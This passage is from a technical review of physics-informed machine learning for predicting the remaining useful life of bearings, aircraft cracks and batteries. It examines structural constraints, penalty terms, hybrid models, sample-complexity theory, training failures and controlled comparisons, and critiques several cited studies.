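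(n f/2)(1 − (d/D) cos φ),

where n is the number of balls, f the shaft's rotation frequency, d the ball diameter, D the diameter of the circle through the ball centres and φ the contact angle. A bearing with 13 balls of 3.5 mm on a 25.6 mm circle, turning 30 times a second with a contact angle of zero, produces 168 strikes a second. For a pit in the inner race the minus sign becomes a plus, and the figure is 222.

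Braun and colleagues don't count such features as physics-informed learning, because the features only transform data the engineer already has. Yet such features can restrict a system more than simulated data does. If the model receives only the vibration strength at these two frequencies, it must give the same prediction for any two recordings that match there, even if one contains a fault visible at other frequencies.

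Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead put the fault frequencies inside a diagnostic network, in a layer that emphasises vibration near them. Training can shift each frequency only within a physically plausible range. These shifts allow for differences between real bearings and the formula, which assumes that the balls roll without slipping.

### Structural constraints

One way to build in irreversible damage is to let the network control how fast damage grows but not whether it grows. At each time step t, the network calculates any number z from the sensor readings, and the model updates its damage estimate D by

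D(t) = D(t − 1) + ln(1 + e^z).

The added term is the softplus function of z, which is always positive, so the damage estimate cannot fall, whatever the readings are. Li and colleagues (2025) used a similar constraint to estimate the wear of milling tools. Applying the softplus to the damage estimate itself would keep the estimate positive but still let it fall.

A monotone network extends this idea to inputs other than time. If all the weights are non-negative and every neuron's response rises with its input, raising any input cannot lower the output. An engineer could use such a network to ensure that higher stress never reduces the predicted rate of crack growth. The constraint still allows many rising functions, as well as a constant rate so low that every crack appears to have a million flights left. Monotonicity therefore rules out some absurd predictions but doesn't limit how long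 after the actual failure the predicted one can fall. If the damage estimate can never decrease over time, later readings also cannot correct an increase caused by a brief sensor fault.

A physical law constrains the model more tightly. Nascimento and Viana (2019), in *Fleet Prognosis with Physics-informed Recurrent Neural Networks*, built Paris' law into a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries its state forward. For each flight t, their model calculates

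a(t) = a(t − 1) + C[ΔK(t)]^m.

A small network with 1,212 adjustable parameters estimates the stress intensity range ΔK in Paris' law from the stress range and the current crack length, while the law's constants C and m stay fixed. The test used 300 simulated aircraft, each flying four times a day. The model received the loads from every flight, but for training it had only one crack measurement from each of 60 aircraft, taken after five years. Training therefore had to trace the error in each predicted crack length back through 7,300 flights. After training, the predicted crack lengths were within 15% of the simulated ones, but the simulation had also used Paris' law to grow the cracks.

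*A framework for Li-ion battery prognosis* (Nascimento, Viana and colleagues, 2023) applies the same approach to batteries, with a recurrent network that integrates simplified equations for the battery's behaviour.

How much Paris' law restricts the model depends on what the network supplies. Suppose it supplies only a stress range s for each flight, calculated from altitude, speed and weight but not from crack length. With m = 3, the crack length a(N) after N flights then obeys

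2[1/√a₀ − 1/√a(N)] = C π^(3/2) Σs³,

where the sum runs over the N flights. The law fixes the form of the answer, and the data only have to determine the stresses. If inspectors find that the crack has grown from 5 mm to 8 mm in 10,000 flights, and the aircraft continues to fly in the same way, the number of flights left before it reaches 50 mm is

10,000 × (1/√0.008 − 1/√0.05) / (1/√0.005 − 1/√0.008) ≈ 22,600.

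C and the stress cancel out, so the engineer doesn't need to know either. A straight line through the same two measurements would give 140,000 flights, which is dangerously late.

The network in Nascimento and Viana's model also receives the crack length, which removes most of this restriction. The network can reproduce any positive growth rate g by setting ΔK to (g/C)^(1/m). A sufficiently flexible network could therefore imitate straight-line growth, or Paris' law with a different exponent. This freedom helps if the assumed law is wrong, but it means an assurance case cannot rely on the model to follow Paris' law.

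The published design doesn't guarantee even that the crack grows. The network's last layer multiplies negative values by a learned factor, and nothing in the design prevents its output, ΔK, from being negative. A negative ΔK would make the crack shrink if m were 3, and the calculation would have no real-valued answer with the m = 3.8 that Nascimento and Viana used. A softplus in the last layer would keep ΔK positive, but an assessor would have to examine the layers to find out that the model needed one.

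Random noise can also invalidate a structural guarantee. *Physically-Constrained Mamba-SDE for Remaining Useful Life Prediction under Irregular Observations* (Zhuang, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a built-in drift towards failure and says that the drift guarantees monotonic degradation. But the model's equation also adds continuous random noise, which moves the health estimate both up and down within any interval, however short. The drift can therefore make the average path fall, but not every path. Training also includes a monotonicity penalty, which would always be zero if every path fell.

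### Penalty terms

Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures the error in its predictions. Engineers can add a second term that measures violations of a physical relation:

L = w₁L_data + w₂L_physics,

where w₁ and w₂ are weights that the engineer chooses.

In the crack example, the network might predict crack length â directly from the number of flights N. Inserting its prediction into Paris' law gives the equation residual

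r(N) = dâ/dN − C[Δσ√(πâ)]³.

The residual is zero wherever the prediction obeys the law. Software can calculate the derivative exactly. L_physics is the average of r² over chosen values of N. Fink and colleagues explain that these values can be picked at random, so they need not coincide with measurements. An engineer could include future flights.

The weights can be hard to choose. A 5 mm crack under a stress range of 100 MPa grows by about 2 × 10⁻⁷ metres per flight. If the network predicted no growth, r² would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. An error of 1 mm in a measured crack length contributes 10⁻⁶ to the data term, or 25 million times as much. With equal weights, the law would therefore have almost no effect on training, but weighting it too heavily would leave the measurements with little effect. Braun and colleagues report that most researchers fix the weights or tune them by trial and error.

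A monotonicity penalty needs no equation for the damage. For n successive predictions of RUL, it is

L_mono = [1/(n − 1)] Σ max(0, RUL(t + 1) − RUL(t)).

If a model predicts an RUL of 100, 99, 103 and then 97 flights, the only rise is 4, and averaging it over the three steps gives a penalty of 1.33. A model that always predicted 100 would incur no penalty, even though the true RUL falls by one with every flight. The sign is also easy to get wrong, as when Fink and colleagues describe a penalty on rises in a health indicator that should fall, but print a formula that subtracts in the wrong order and would penalise the falls.

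Fassi and colleagues (2024) penalised both rising and out-of-range predictions when estimating the RUL of power transistors. A review, *AI-driven lithium-ion battery health prediction*, describes another version, which applies a penalty when the slope of estimated health against a feature of the charging curve has the wrong sign.

*Physics-informed neural network for lithium-ion battery degradation stable modeling and prognosis* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2024) combines both kinds of penalty in a system for real batteries. One network estimates a battery's health from its cycle number and 16 features of the last part of charging. A second network estimates how fast health should decline. The loss includes the error in estimated health and penalties for violating the degradation equation and for estimated health that rises from one cycle to the next. But the degradation equation comes from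 the second network, because the researchers considered the electrochemical equations too complex to use. Even if the health estimates satisfied the equation exactly, that would show only that the two learned networks agree, not that either follows a known law of battery chemistry.

A penalty can contain even less physics. *Predicting System Degradation with a Guided Neural Network Approach* describes a model of high-temperature metal fatigue in which the only added physics was a penalty for predicting lives below 0 or above 100,000 cycles.

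A network trained with a penalty can still represent functions that violate the physical law. The penalty discourages violations only at the points used in training, and even there a violation may remain if it reduces the data error enough. Fink and colleagues list "hard physics constraints" among the advantages of equation-residual penalties, but warn that poorly chosen weights can destroy physical consistency. Braun and colleagues' term, "soft constraints", is more accurate. In *Constraint-Guided Learning of Data-driven Health Indicator Models*, Tefera, Van Baelen and colleagues (2025) avoid the weighting problem by steering each training step towards the constraints, but this doesn't guarantee that the constraints hold for new bearings either.

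### Hybrid models

In a hybrid model, the physical and learned parts both run in service. When they run in parallel, the physical model makes a prediction and the network adds a correction g(x), calculated from the sensor data x:

RUL = RUL_physical + g(x).

Kohtz and Wang (2022) corrected a physical model in this way to estimate battery capacity. A simple formula predicted the battery's voltage, and a network learned the difference between that prediction and the measured voltage.

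If the correction has no limit, the physical model guarantees nothing. The network can cancel the physical prediction and replace it with any other, so the combination can represent everything that the network could represent alone. An engineer can limit the correction to 20% with

RUL = RUL_physical × [1 + 0.2 tanh g(x)],

because tanh always lies between −1 and 1. For the crack with a calculated life of 34,700 flights, the result must then lie between 27,800 and 41,700. This guarantees agreement with the physical model but not with the real crack. If the stress range were actually 110 MPa, the true life of 26,100 flights would lie outside the permitted range, and no amount of training could produce the right answer.

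In a series arrangement, the network can take the physical model's estimates as inputs. Shi, Rivera and Wu (2022) estimated a battery's degradation using equations for the effects of temperature, load, charge level and rest periods. One network combined this estimate with monitoring data, and another forecast when the battery would reach its end-of-life threshold. As with simulated data, the final network's predictions are not guaranteed to satisfy the physical equations.

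Kundu, Darpe and Kulkarni (2024) connected the parts in the opposite order for gearboxes. Their learned model uses vibration to estimate the pitted area, and a pit-growth equation inspired by Paris' law then calculates how many cycles remain. The forecast always follows that equation, but any error in the estimated area carries into the forecast. In the crack example, if a learned model mistook an 8 mm crack for a 5 mm one, Paris' law would predict 34,700 flights instead of 24,100, so the forecast would put failure 10,600 flights too late despite being physically consistent.

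Nascimento and Viana also call their crack model a hybrid. Braun and colleagues classify such designs as structural, because the physical law is part of the network and training adjusts the weights through it.

### Secure knowledge and habits of the data

The assumptions that engineers build into prognostic models range from universal laws to patterns seen in a few datasets. Those imposed as structural constraints deserve the most scrutiny, because later data cannot override them.

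| Assumption | Basis | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, mass and electric charge are conserved | Universal physical laws | Systems with an unmeasured flow, such as a leak or heat loss |
| A crack does not shrink | Irreversible damage | Repaired or replaced parts, and noisy measurements |
| Paris' law holds with fixed C and m | Curves fitted to laboratory tests | Very short cracks, the last stage before fracture, and cracks that have had an overload |
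| Health declines along a set curve, such as an exponential | A convenient description of past data | Other kinds of fault and changing use |
| Vibration rises steadily as a bearing wears | A pattern in some records | Sudden failures, and pits whose edges wear smooth |

Conservation laws are the most secure kind of physical knowledge to build into a model, but they can still be applied incorrectly. An energy balance for a gearbox, for example, must include the heat lost through its casing. A model that enforces the balance without that term will attribute the missing energy to something else, perhaps friction in a healthy bearing.

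Paris' law has a weaker basis. Nascimento and Viana acknowledge that at least parts of such damage models are often curves fitted to controlled experiments. In the version where the network supplies only the stress, the law also implicitly assumes that the order of the flights makes no difference, because crack length depends on the sum of the cubed stresses. But in real metal, one severe load can slow a crack's growth for many cycles. The model could not learn this effect from any amount of data, because no choice of stresses for individual flights makes their order matter.

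Assumed degradation curves are an even weaker form of physical knowledge. In *Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Prognostics Using Multimodal Knowledge for RUL Prediction*, Goglio, Zarouchas and Arias Chao describe health at time t as 1 − bt^p, where b differs between units and p sets the shape of the decline across a fleet. Their first models treated p as known and constant. They later called this unrealistic, because engineers don't normally know the curve beforehand, and developed a version in which p changes with the level of damage.

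A relation that looks physical in one dataset can reverse in another. Wang and colleagues calculated how charging features varied with health in 387 batteries. Two features rose with health in batteries with nickel-cobalt cathodes but fell with it in lithium iron phosphate batteries. A penalty that enforced the first pattern would bias a model of lithium iron phosphate batteries toward the wrong trend.

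Monotonicity is harder to classify, because it may be true of the damage but false of the quantity the model predicts. A lithium-ion cell can regain some capacity after a rest, even though its chemical ageing has not reversed. Tefera and colleagues require a bearing's health indicator to fall from each measurement to the next. That is reasonable for steady wear, but not for the PRONOSTIA bearings that gave little warning of failure. Fink and colleagues add that maintenance, shocks and changes in operating conditions can interrupt a steady decline.

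Remaining life can also rise while damage grows. With the values of C and m used above, a 20 mm crack has about 4,250 flights left at a stress range of 130 MPa. If the airline moves the aircraft to gentler routes with a stress range of 92.5 MPa, the figure rises to 11,800. A constraint that RUL may never increase would rule out this correct prediction, so engineers should instead require that damage, here crack length, never decreases, and calculate RUL from that.

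A model that treats damage as irreversible also needs an exception for repairs, so that it resets its estimate when a mechanic replaces the part. This makes the maintenance record a safety-critical input. If the record omits a replacement, the model will keep counting the old part's damage and recommend removing the new part too early. If the record lists a replacement that never happened, the model will treat a worn part as new.

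## How much data can prior knowledge save, and what does a wrong assumption cost?

Physical knowledge restricts the functions a model can learn, so the model should need fewer recorded failures to choose among them. But if the knowledge is wrong, the restriction may exclude the true relation. Le and Nguyen (2026) calculate the size of both effects in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction*. Their reasoning about the direction of each effect is sound, but the reduction in data they predict is much less certain.

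### Counting failures instead of readings

Readings from the same engine are not independent, so Le and Nguyen reduce each run-to-failure trajectory to a single number, the squared error in predicted remaining useful life (RUL) averaged over that engine's life. A hundred engines give a hundred independent numbers, no matter how often the sensors take readings. The theory also caps RUL at a limit B, so no engine's number can exceed B².

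The number of trajectories needed depends on how flexible the model is, which the theory measures with the pseudo-dimension, p. This is the largest number of examples that can be chosen, each with its own threshold, so that for every possible pattern of predictions above and below those thresholds, some version of the model produces it. A linear formula for 21 sensors has 21 slopes and an intercept, so its p is 22.

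For n trajectories, the theory guarantees with probability 1 − δ that a model's average squared error on the training engines differs from its expected error on new ones by at most

B² √{[2p ln(2en/p) + 2 ln(4/δ)] / n}.

On FD001, the simplest of the C-MAPSS sets of simulated jet engines, B is 125 cycles. Suppose a developer wants this gap to be below 400, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 20 cycles if the model fits its training data perfectly. At 95% confidence, the formula requires about 870,000 engines for p = 23 and 12 million for p = 320. With the 100 engines in FD001, the bound guarantees nothing in either case because it is larger than B², the maximum possible squared error.

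Such bounds are pessimistic because they hold for any fleet and for every version of the model. Le and Nguyen also show that the squared error can fall in proportion to p/n, much faster than √(p/n), if the signs of wear are strong compared with the noise and the model can represent the right answer. For planning, they use a simpler formula based on this faster rate:

root-mean-square error = 0.126 B √(p/n).

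Le and Nguyen set the constant from a single calibration, choosing it so that an LSTM (long short-term memory network, a kind of recurrent network) with p = 320 would have an error of 20 cycles after training on 200 engines. The published LSTM they used as a reference had a lower error, 16.2 cycles, after training on 100 engines.

### What correct physics saves

The physics-informed design that Le and Nguyen analyse uses a known degradation curve to convert sensor readings into an estimate of the damage so far. A small learned formula then turns that estimate into RUL. With a linear formula for 21 sensors and one unknown parameter in the curve, p is 22 + 1 = 23. The number of trajectories needed is roughly proportional to p, so the requirement falls from about 200 engines to 14.

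| Model without physics | p without physics | p with physics | Predicted saving in trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 22 | 23 | None |
| LSTM, 5,000 weights | 320 | 23 | 93% |
| Convolutional network, 10,000 weights | 640 | 23 | 96% |
| Transformer, 50,000 weights | 3,200 | 23 | 99% |

The linear formula in the first row already has a p of 22 without any physics, so the 93% saving comes from replacing the LSTM with a much simpler model. The physics gives a reason to expect that such a simple model will be accurate. This argument applies only to physics built into the model's structure, since simulated data and penalty terms do not reduce p.

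It is unclear how Le and Nguyen obtained the figure of 320 for p. They say it is on the order of the number of weights times the number of layers, but for their LSTM that product is 5,120 × 2 = 10,240. That allows for a constant factor, but they do not justify a factor of 1/32. They cite a theorem about networks with piecewise-linear responses, while a standard LSTM has smooth ones. If p were 10,240, the same calibration would imply that a developer with the right physics needs data from less than half an engine.

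Even with a reliable p, the predicted saving would be a ratio of two upper bounds. If the bound for the network is looser than the bound for the physics-informed model, the ratio exaggerates the saving. Le and Nguyen also prove a lower bound, again proportional to p/n, that no learning method can beat. But it applies to the hardest problem for a given p, and a large network might learn a simple wear curve from far fewer trajectories than this bound implies.

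Other theorists are still working on how to measure the benefit. *Understanding Generalization in Physics Informed Models through Affine Variety Dimensions* (2025) bases its measure of complexity on the dimension of the set of solutions that satisfy the physical constraints. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) says the literature does not yet clearly explain how physical equations change the rate of learning, and proposes a way to estimate the effect numerically. According to *Fast Learning Rates for Physics-Informed Kernel Methods* (2026), a model with enough information about the physics learns at the same rate as if it knew the physical constraint exactly, so further information does not improve the rate.

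### The cost of the wrong curve

If the assumed curve is wrong, Le and Nguyen bound the average squared error by

Δ + (a constant) × B²p/n.

The second term falls as developers collect more trajectories, but the bias Δ does not. Δ is the squared error of the best model that the wrong assumption allows.

Suppose the damage to a bearing is τ³, where τ is the fraction of its life that has passed, so damage reaches 1 at failure. A model that assumes linear growth will treat the damage as the fraction of life used. If the bearing lasts five hours, its damage after two and a half hours is 0.5³, or 12.5%. The model therefore predicts that 87.5% of its life remains, or nearly four and a half hours, when only two and a half hours remain.

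The average squared error over the bearing's life, as a fraction of that life squared, is

∫₀¹ (τ − τ³)² dτ = 1/3 − 2/5 + 1/7 = 8/105 ≈ 0.076.

Its square root is 0.276, so the error never falls below about 28% of mean life, however many bearings the developer tests. For the six PRONOSTIA training bearings, which lasted 15,760 seconds on average, this minimum error is about 72 minutes. If all bearings had the same life, a model that used no sensor data and always predicted half of that life would do almost as well, with an error of 29%.

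Squared error also doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. This model always overestimates RUL, the dangerous direction, because τ³ is smaller than τ throughout the bearing's life.

The 28% figure is the minimum error for a line that runs exactly from no damage at the start to full damage at failure. Fitting the line's slope and intercept would reduce the minimum error to a little over 11%. The linear formula in the physics-informed design allows this, so 28% may overstate the minimum error for that design.

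Some wrong assumptions cause much smaller errors. Le and Nguyen calculate that assuming exponential growth when the true growth is cubic gives a Δ of only 0.001 times mean life squared, or an error of about 3%. But this holds only if the exponential can curve upwards. Under their original definition, exponential damage slows down with age, so its closest fit to cubic growth is a straight line, which gives the 28% error again. An engineer therefore needs to know whether wear speeds up or slows down, even if the exact formula matters less.

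### Can a wrong model win with six bearings?

With very little data, a simple model can beat a flexible one even if its physics is wrong, because the flexible model has too few examples to settle on a good function. Le and Nguyen illustrate this by adding Δ to the squared error from their planning formula. For the PRONOSTIA bearings, with B = 25,000 seconds, their method gives these errors as a percentage of mean life:

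| Training bearings | Correct cubic model (p = 4) | Wrong linear model (p = 4) | Network without physics (p = 130) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16% | 32% | 93% |
| 20 | 9% | 29% | 51% |
| 66 | 5% | 28% | 28% |
| 200 | 3% | 28% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 28% | 7% |

By this calculation, the network needs about 66 bearings to match the wrong model. The general principle is sound, but these bearings do not demonstrate it, because the network's predicted error of 93% with six bearings is implausibly high. The published errors that Le and Nguyen collected for these bearings range from 1,500 to 4,500 seconds, with a median of around 3,000, or 19% of mean life. The wrong linear model's error could not fall below 4,343 seconds with any amount of data, so it would do worse than most published methods.

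A wrong penalty may cost less in the long run than a wrong structure. Scampicchio, Toso and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-informed learning under mixing*, study models trained with a penalty for violating a linear differential equation. If T is the number of observations, their bound on the squared error has the form

A/T^d + B′/T, with d less than 1.

A depends on how badly the true system violates the assumed equation. If the equation is exactly right, A is zero and the error falls as 1/T. If it is wrong, the first term shrinks more slowly than 1/T but still tends to zero, because the model can still learn the true function despite the penalty. For example, if d is 0.8, cutting the first term to a tenth takes about 18 times as many observations, compared with ten times for the second.

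Scampicchio and colleagues assume that the model can represent the true system and that the developer reduces the penalty's weight appropriately as data accumulate. Choosing between a penalty and a structural constraint therefore partly means choosing between the ability to recover from a wrong assumption and the guarantee of a property. *Complexity Dependent Error Rates for Physics-informed Statistical Learning via the Small-ball Method* (Marcondes, 2025) also analyses this trade-off, for physical knowledge expressed as linear equations. Recovery under a penalty is slow, and few prognostic developers will have data on enough failures to benefit from it.

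### Parts removed halfway through life

Most records from safety-critical service end before the part fails. How much this matters depends on when the signs of wear appear. Le and Nguyen measure the information at each age by the square of the slope of the damage curve, since a steep curve makes it easier to tell one stage of wear from the next. For cubic damage the slope is 3τ², and its square is 9τ⁴. The share of the information available by a fraction c of life is therefore

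∫₀ᶜ 9τ⁴ dτ / ∫₀¹ 9τ⁴ dτ = c⁵.

A record that stops halfway through life is worth 0.5⁵, or 1/32, of a complete trajectory, so a developer would need 192 such records to replace six. About three records that continue to 80% of life would replace one complete trajectory.

The factor of 32 applies to estimating a part's present damage. Predicting when the part will fail is harder, and Le and Nguyen derive a share of c⁷ for that task. One complete trajectory is then equivalent to 128 half-life records, so replacing six complete trajectories would take 768 half-life records.

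Both factors depend on the assumption that the developer already knows the damage is cubic. Cubic damage reaches only an eighth of its final value by mid-life, so noisy records from the first half of life are poor evidence of how steeply the curve will rise later. A developer who has only these records must rely heavily on the assumed curve and has little chance of discovering an error in it. The calculation also depends on the assumption that operators remove parts without regard to their condition, but mechanics usually try to remove the worst parts first.

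Le and Nguyen assume that battery capacity fades fastest at the start. Under their formula for present damage, a record that ends at half-life is then worth 99% of a complete one, so their planning example treats 200 cells removed at half-life as 198 complete trajectories. But they warn elsewhere that the formula is unreliable for predicting battery failure. Under their method for failure time, the value is about 69%, and the same 200 cells are equivalent to about 138 complete trajectories.

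### How the theory compares with published results

Le and Nguyen compared their predictions with published results for engines, batteries and bearings, and report agreement within a factor of 2.5 on average. The predicted error was two to eight times the observed error. That margin is reasonable for an upper bound, but the comparisons do not test the main claim because they include no observed value for how much data physics saves.

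Le and Nguyen note that physics-informed models reach errors of 13 to 14 cycles on FD001, about the same as the best networks without physics. For bearings, they cite a review reporting that physics-based features at least halved the error, while their own formula predicts a 5.7-fold reduction. They do not run a direct test, which would train a physics-informed model on 14 engines and an LSTM on 200, then check whether their errors match.

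One of Le and Nguyen's comparisons suggests that a small p can be misleading. They give a simple recurrent network a p of 48, for which the planning formula predicts an error of 11 cycles with 100 engines, but the published error was 23.8 cycles, the worst of the four networks they compared. They reasonably explain that the network was too simple to represent the problem well, a limitation the formula does not account for. A physics-informed model with a p of 23 could have the same weakness.

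Other checks are difficult to interpret:

- The battery comparison takes p from a convolutional network, but the published error came from a much simpler linear method. It also compares a root-mean-square prediction with an average absolute error.
- The theory predicts that differences between engines should cause an error of about 28 cycles on FD001, based on the measured spread of lifetimes. Le and Nguyen reduced that spread from 25% to 10% of mean life to allow for differences that a model can learn to recognise, which brought the prediction down to 11 cycles. The observed minimum was about 10.
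- When they trained the battery method on different numbers of cells, its error fell as n^(−0.41), with a 95% range of 0.28 to 0.54 for the exponent. They expected an exponent of 1 and got closer to it by subtracting an estimated minimum error. But an exponent of 1 applies to squared errors, and these were percentages. The planning formula implies 0.5, which lies within the original range, so this result supports the theory better than Le and Nguyen suggest.

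Two assumptions would limit what the theory could contribute to an assurance case, even if it were well tested. The engines in service must come from the same fleet as those used in training, which Le and Nguyen call the most consequential limitation for field use. The results also concern average squared error, while safety depends on rare large errors at the end of life. Suppose a model predicts RUL perfectly on every FD001 engine until the last five cycles, when it reports 75 cycles remaining. It would miss every failure, but its root-mean-square error over an average life of 192 cycles would be only about 12 cycles.

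### When the physics is right but training fails

The theory assumes that training finds the model that best fits the data. Training a physics-informed neural network, which is penalized for violating a differential equation, can fail to find that model even when the equation is correct.

*Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) uses the convection equation to show the problem. This equation describes a wave moving at constant speed without changing shape, and its exact solution here is sin(x − βt), where β is the speed. The network's error was 90% at a speed of 30 and 96% at 40. When training began with slow waves and gradually increased the speed, the same network's errors fell to 2% and 5%. The network could therefore represent the solution, but ordinary training had not found it. The researchers concluded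 that the penalty for violating the equation made the loss too difficult to minimise.

In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) later offered another explanation, which was rounding. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the training software could no longer register small improvements and stopped too soon. Switching to 64-bit numbers cut the error at a speed of 50 from 69% to 0.6% and also solved the other three standard test problems.

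*PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (Andersen and Matsubara, 2026) showed that greater numerical precision is not always enough. A 64-bit network solved the wave equation when training checked the equation at 10,201 points, but failed when it checked only 144. In the second case, the network satisfied the equation at the training points but violated it between them. Penalising how sharply the violation changes around each point reduced the error to 0.04%, still with 144 points. Andersen and Matsubara accept that some equations are also hard to optimise, so the explanations are partly compatible.

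The same failure could be dangerous in a prognostic model. Suppose a network predicts crack length from the number of flights, with a penalty for violating Paris' law. A crack length that stays at zero satisfies the law, because the law gives no growth at zero length. The network could therefore match a measured length of 5 mm at the start, drop to zero between two training points and stay there, predicting that the panel will never fail. Regular crack measurements would make this much less likely. The convection and wave tests had no measurements after the starting time, so they are harder in this respect than many prognostic problems.

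Developers can detect this kind of overfitting by checking the equation at many points that training did not use, but a small violation at those points does not prove that the solution is good. Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, trained 64 pairs of networks on problems with two physical relations. One network in each pair satisfied the second relation by design, while the other had only a weak penalty for violating it. In 53 pairs, the penalised network satisfied the main equation better but clearly violated the second relation, so a developer who compared only the main equation would have chosen the wrong network. Similarly, if a crack model predicted length and growth rate separately, the two might satisfy Paris' law even though the length did not increase at the predicted rate.

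Musah also found a failure that none of these checks caught. A network built to favour four vortices in a fluid still produced them, at about 95% of their original strength, after Musah removed the force that was supposed to drive the flow. Developers could run a similar test on a prognostic model with a built-in wear curve by giving it data from a healthy machine. If the model still predicts the usual decline, the prediction comes from the assumed curve rather than the sensor data.

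Researchers have developed many remedies since 2021. *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups them into changes to the form of the equation, the way constraints enter, the network's representation, the optimiser and the choice of training points. *LIGO-PINN* (2026) reports that several of the earlier remedies require a lot of computation or still fail on complex equations, and proposes learning better starting weights. *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) studies training in the limit of extremely large networks, so its results do not guarantee that a network of practical size will converge.

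A simpler safeguard for many prognostic models is to compare the network's answer with a conventional numerical solution across the whole range of loads and starting conditions. Ordinary numerical methods can solve Paris' law and similar wear equations quickly and accurately. Agreement would show that training had worked, but both answers would be wrong if the equation did not describe the part.

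## Do physics-informed models predict better in controlled comparisons?

Physics-informed models nearly always do better in published comparisons, but few of these comparisons isolate the effect of the physics. That requires training two versions of a model that differ only in the physical knowledge, then testing both on machines not used in training. In the experiments that come closest to this standard, adding physics improved predictions for some bearings and worsened them for others, depending largely on whether the assumed physics matched how the bearing wore.

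### A review of 212 studies

The largest survey of the field is the systematic review by Braun and colleagues. They searched two databases of published research and a preprint server for work from 2012 to May 2025, and had 4,982 records after removing duplicates and incomplete entries. Two reviewers screened 1,528 of these, in an order set by software that learned from their decisions which records were likely to be relevant. They judged 384 relevant, too many to review, so they kept the 212 that appeared in higher-ranked journals, at recognised conferences or as preprints. After reading these in full, they excluded 83 as outside the review's scope. The detailed findings come from the remaining 129 papers, 11 of which are earlier reviews.

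Braun and colleagues excluded transport systems and drones from their selection, although a few of the included studies involve turbofan engines. They probably also missed some recent work, because they stopped the second round of screening at a preset limit of one-third of the records while they were still finding relevant papers.

Better accuracy was the most consistent benefit reported. It appeared for fault detection, diagnosis, health assessment and prognosis, and for every way of adding physics. But about half the studies concerned lithium-ion batteries or bearings, which have well-understood physics and the most public data. Batteries and bearings each account for 15 of the 98 datasets in one catalogue.

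Only a minority of the studies included a clear ablation, a test that removes one component and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. K. Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this for milling tools, and their physics-informed model was clearly more accurate than an otherwise identical one without physics. More often, researchers compared an elaborate physics-informed model with a simple standard one, so the extra accuracy could have come from the larger network or more careful tuning. Five studies added physics in several ways at once without measuring what each contributed. Braun and colleagues found even less support for claims about robustness and interpretability.

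An ablation can also leave out the most important test, which is removing the physics. *Toward accurate RUL and SoH estimation using reinforced graph-based physics-informed neural networks* (2025) tests its model without other components but not without the physics. The error on the PHM2012 bearings is 0.078 for the complete model, 0.092 without the reinforcement-learning agents and 0.082 without another module.

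None of the studies in the review linked better accuracy to better maintenance decisions or lower costs. A smaller average error may not change when a mechanic removes a part.

### One network and two assumptions

In *Remaining Useful Life Prediction Using Constraint-Guided Learning with Limited Physical Knowledge*, Lemmens, Rombouts and colleagues (2026) tested two physical assumptions with a single recurrent network. The first is that remaining useful life (RUL) never rises, and the second is that RUL moves in the opposite direction to vibration energy. The network predicted RUL on a scale from 1 at the start of a run to 0 at failure, so an error of 0.165 is 16.5% of the run.

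The researchers imposed each assumption in two ways. They added a penalty term to the loss, trying three weights, and separately used constraint-guided gradient descent, which changes the training steps instead.

In ordinary gradient descent, the software calculates a gradient g, which describes how the error depends on each of the network's parameters, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The constraint-guided version also checks whether the predictions break a rule. If they do, it replaces g with

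g + R d max(‖g‖, ε).

The vector d is a direction of length 1 that reduces the violation, and R is a constant greater than 1. The correction is therefore longer than g, so the combined step moves towards obeying the rule even if g points the opposite way. The small number ε keeps the correction from vanishing when g is close to zero.

Tefera and colleagues illustrate the method with two numbers, 3 and 1, where the rule requires the first to be no greater than the second. For a bearing, these could be a prediction of three hours left that follows an earlier prediction of one hour. The correction lowers the later prediction and raises the earlier one by equal amounts until both are two hours. For a longer sequence, the method compares each prediction's rank with its place in time and makes the largest adjustments to those furthest out of order.

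Lemmens and colleagues trained their constraint-guided networks without the usual error term. They required predictions to be at least 0.9 in the first 5% of a run, at most 0.1 in the last 5%, and between −0.05 and 1.05 throughout. The only other constraint was either the monotonicity rule or the energy rule.

The comparison used two datasets, each with two bearings for training, one for validation and two for testing. PHM2012 is the public set from the PRONOSTIA rig. The other is a private set from Flanders Make, a Belgian research centre. The damaged bearings in that set started with a small dent in the outer race. The table gives the root-mean-square errors, averaged over ten training runs with different random starting points.

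| Training method | PHM2012, 1-3 | PHM2012, 1-4 | Private, 14 Feb | Private, 18 Feb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No physics (baseline) | 0.165 | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.135 |
| Monotonicity penalty, low weight | 0.182 | 0.215 | 0.138 | 0.107 |
| Monotonicity penalty, medium weight | 0.183 | 0.209 | 0.148 | 0.114 |
| Monotonicity penalty, high weight | 0.217 | 0.219 | 0.165 | 0.143 |
| Monotonicity, constraint-guided | 0.125 | 0.180 | 0.247 | 0.223 |
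| Energy penalty, low weight | 0.167 | 0.211 | 0.147 | 0.134 |
| Energy penalty, medium weight | 0.174 | 0.200 | 0.134 | 0.097 |
| Energy penalty, high weight | 0.225 | 0.247 | 0.145 | 0.100 |
| Energy, constraint-guided | 0.526 | 0.509 | 0.250 | 0.200 |

Constraint-guided monotonicity gave the lowest errors on both PHM2012 bearings but did much worse than the baseline on the private bearings. A developer who tested it on only one dataset could have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

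### Why the same rule helped and harmed

The vibration records explain most of these differences. On PHM2012 bearing 1-3, vibration barely changed for nearly five hours, then increased across a wide range of frequencies just before failure. Because its inputs changed so little, the network trained for monotonicity produced a smooth, almost straight decline between the required start and end values. The correct answer on this scale is also a straight line, so the improvement may come more from the shape of the target than from the physics of wear.

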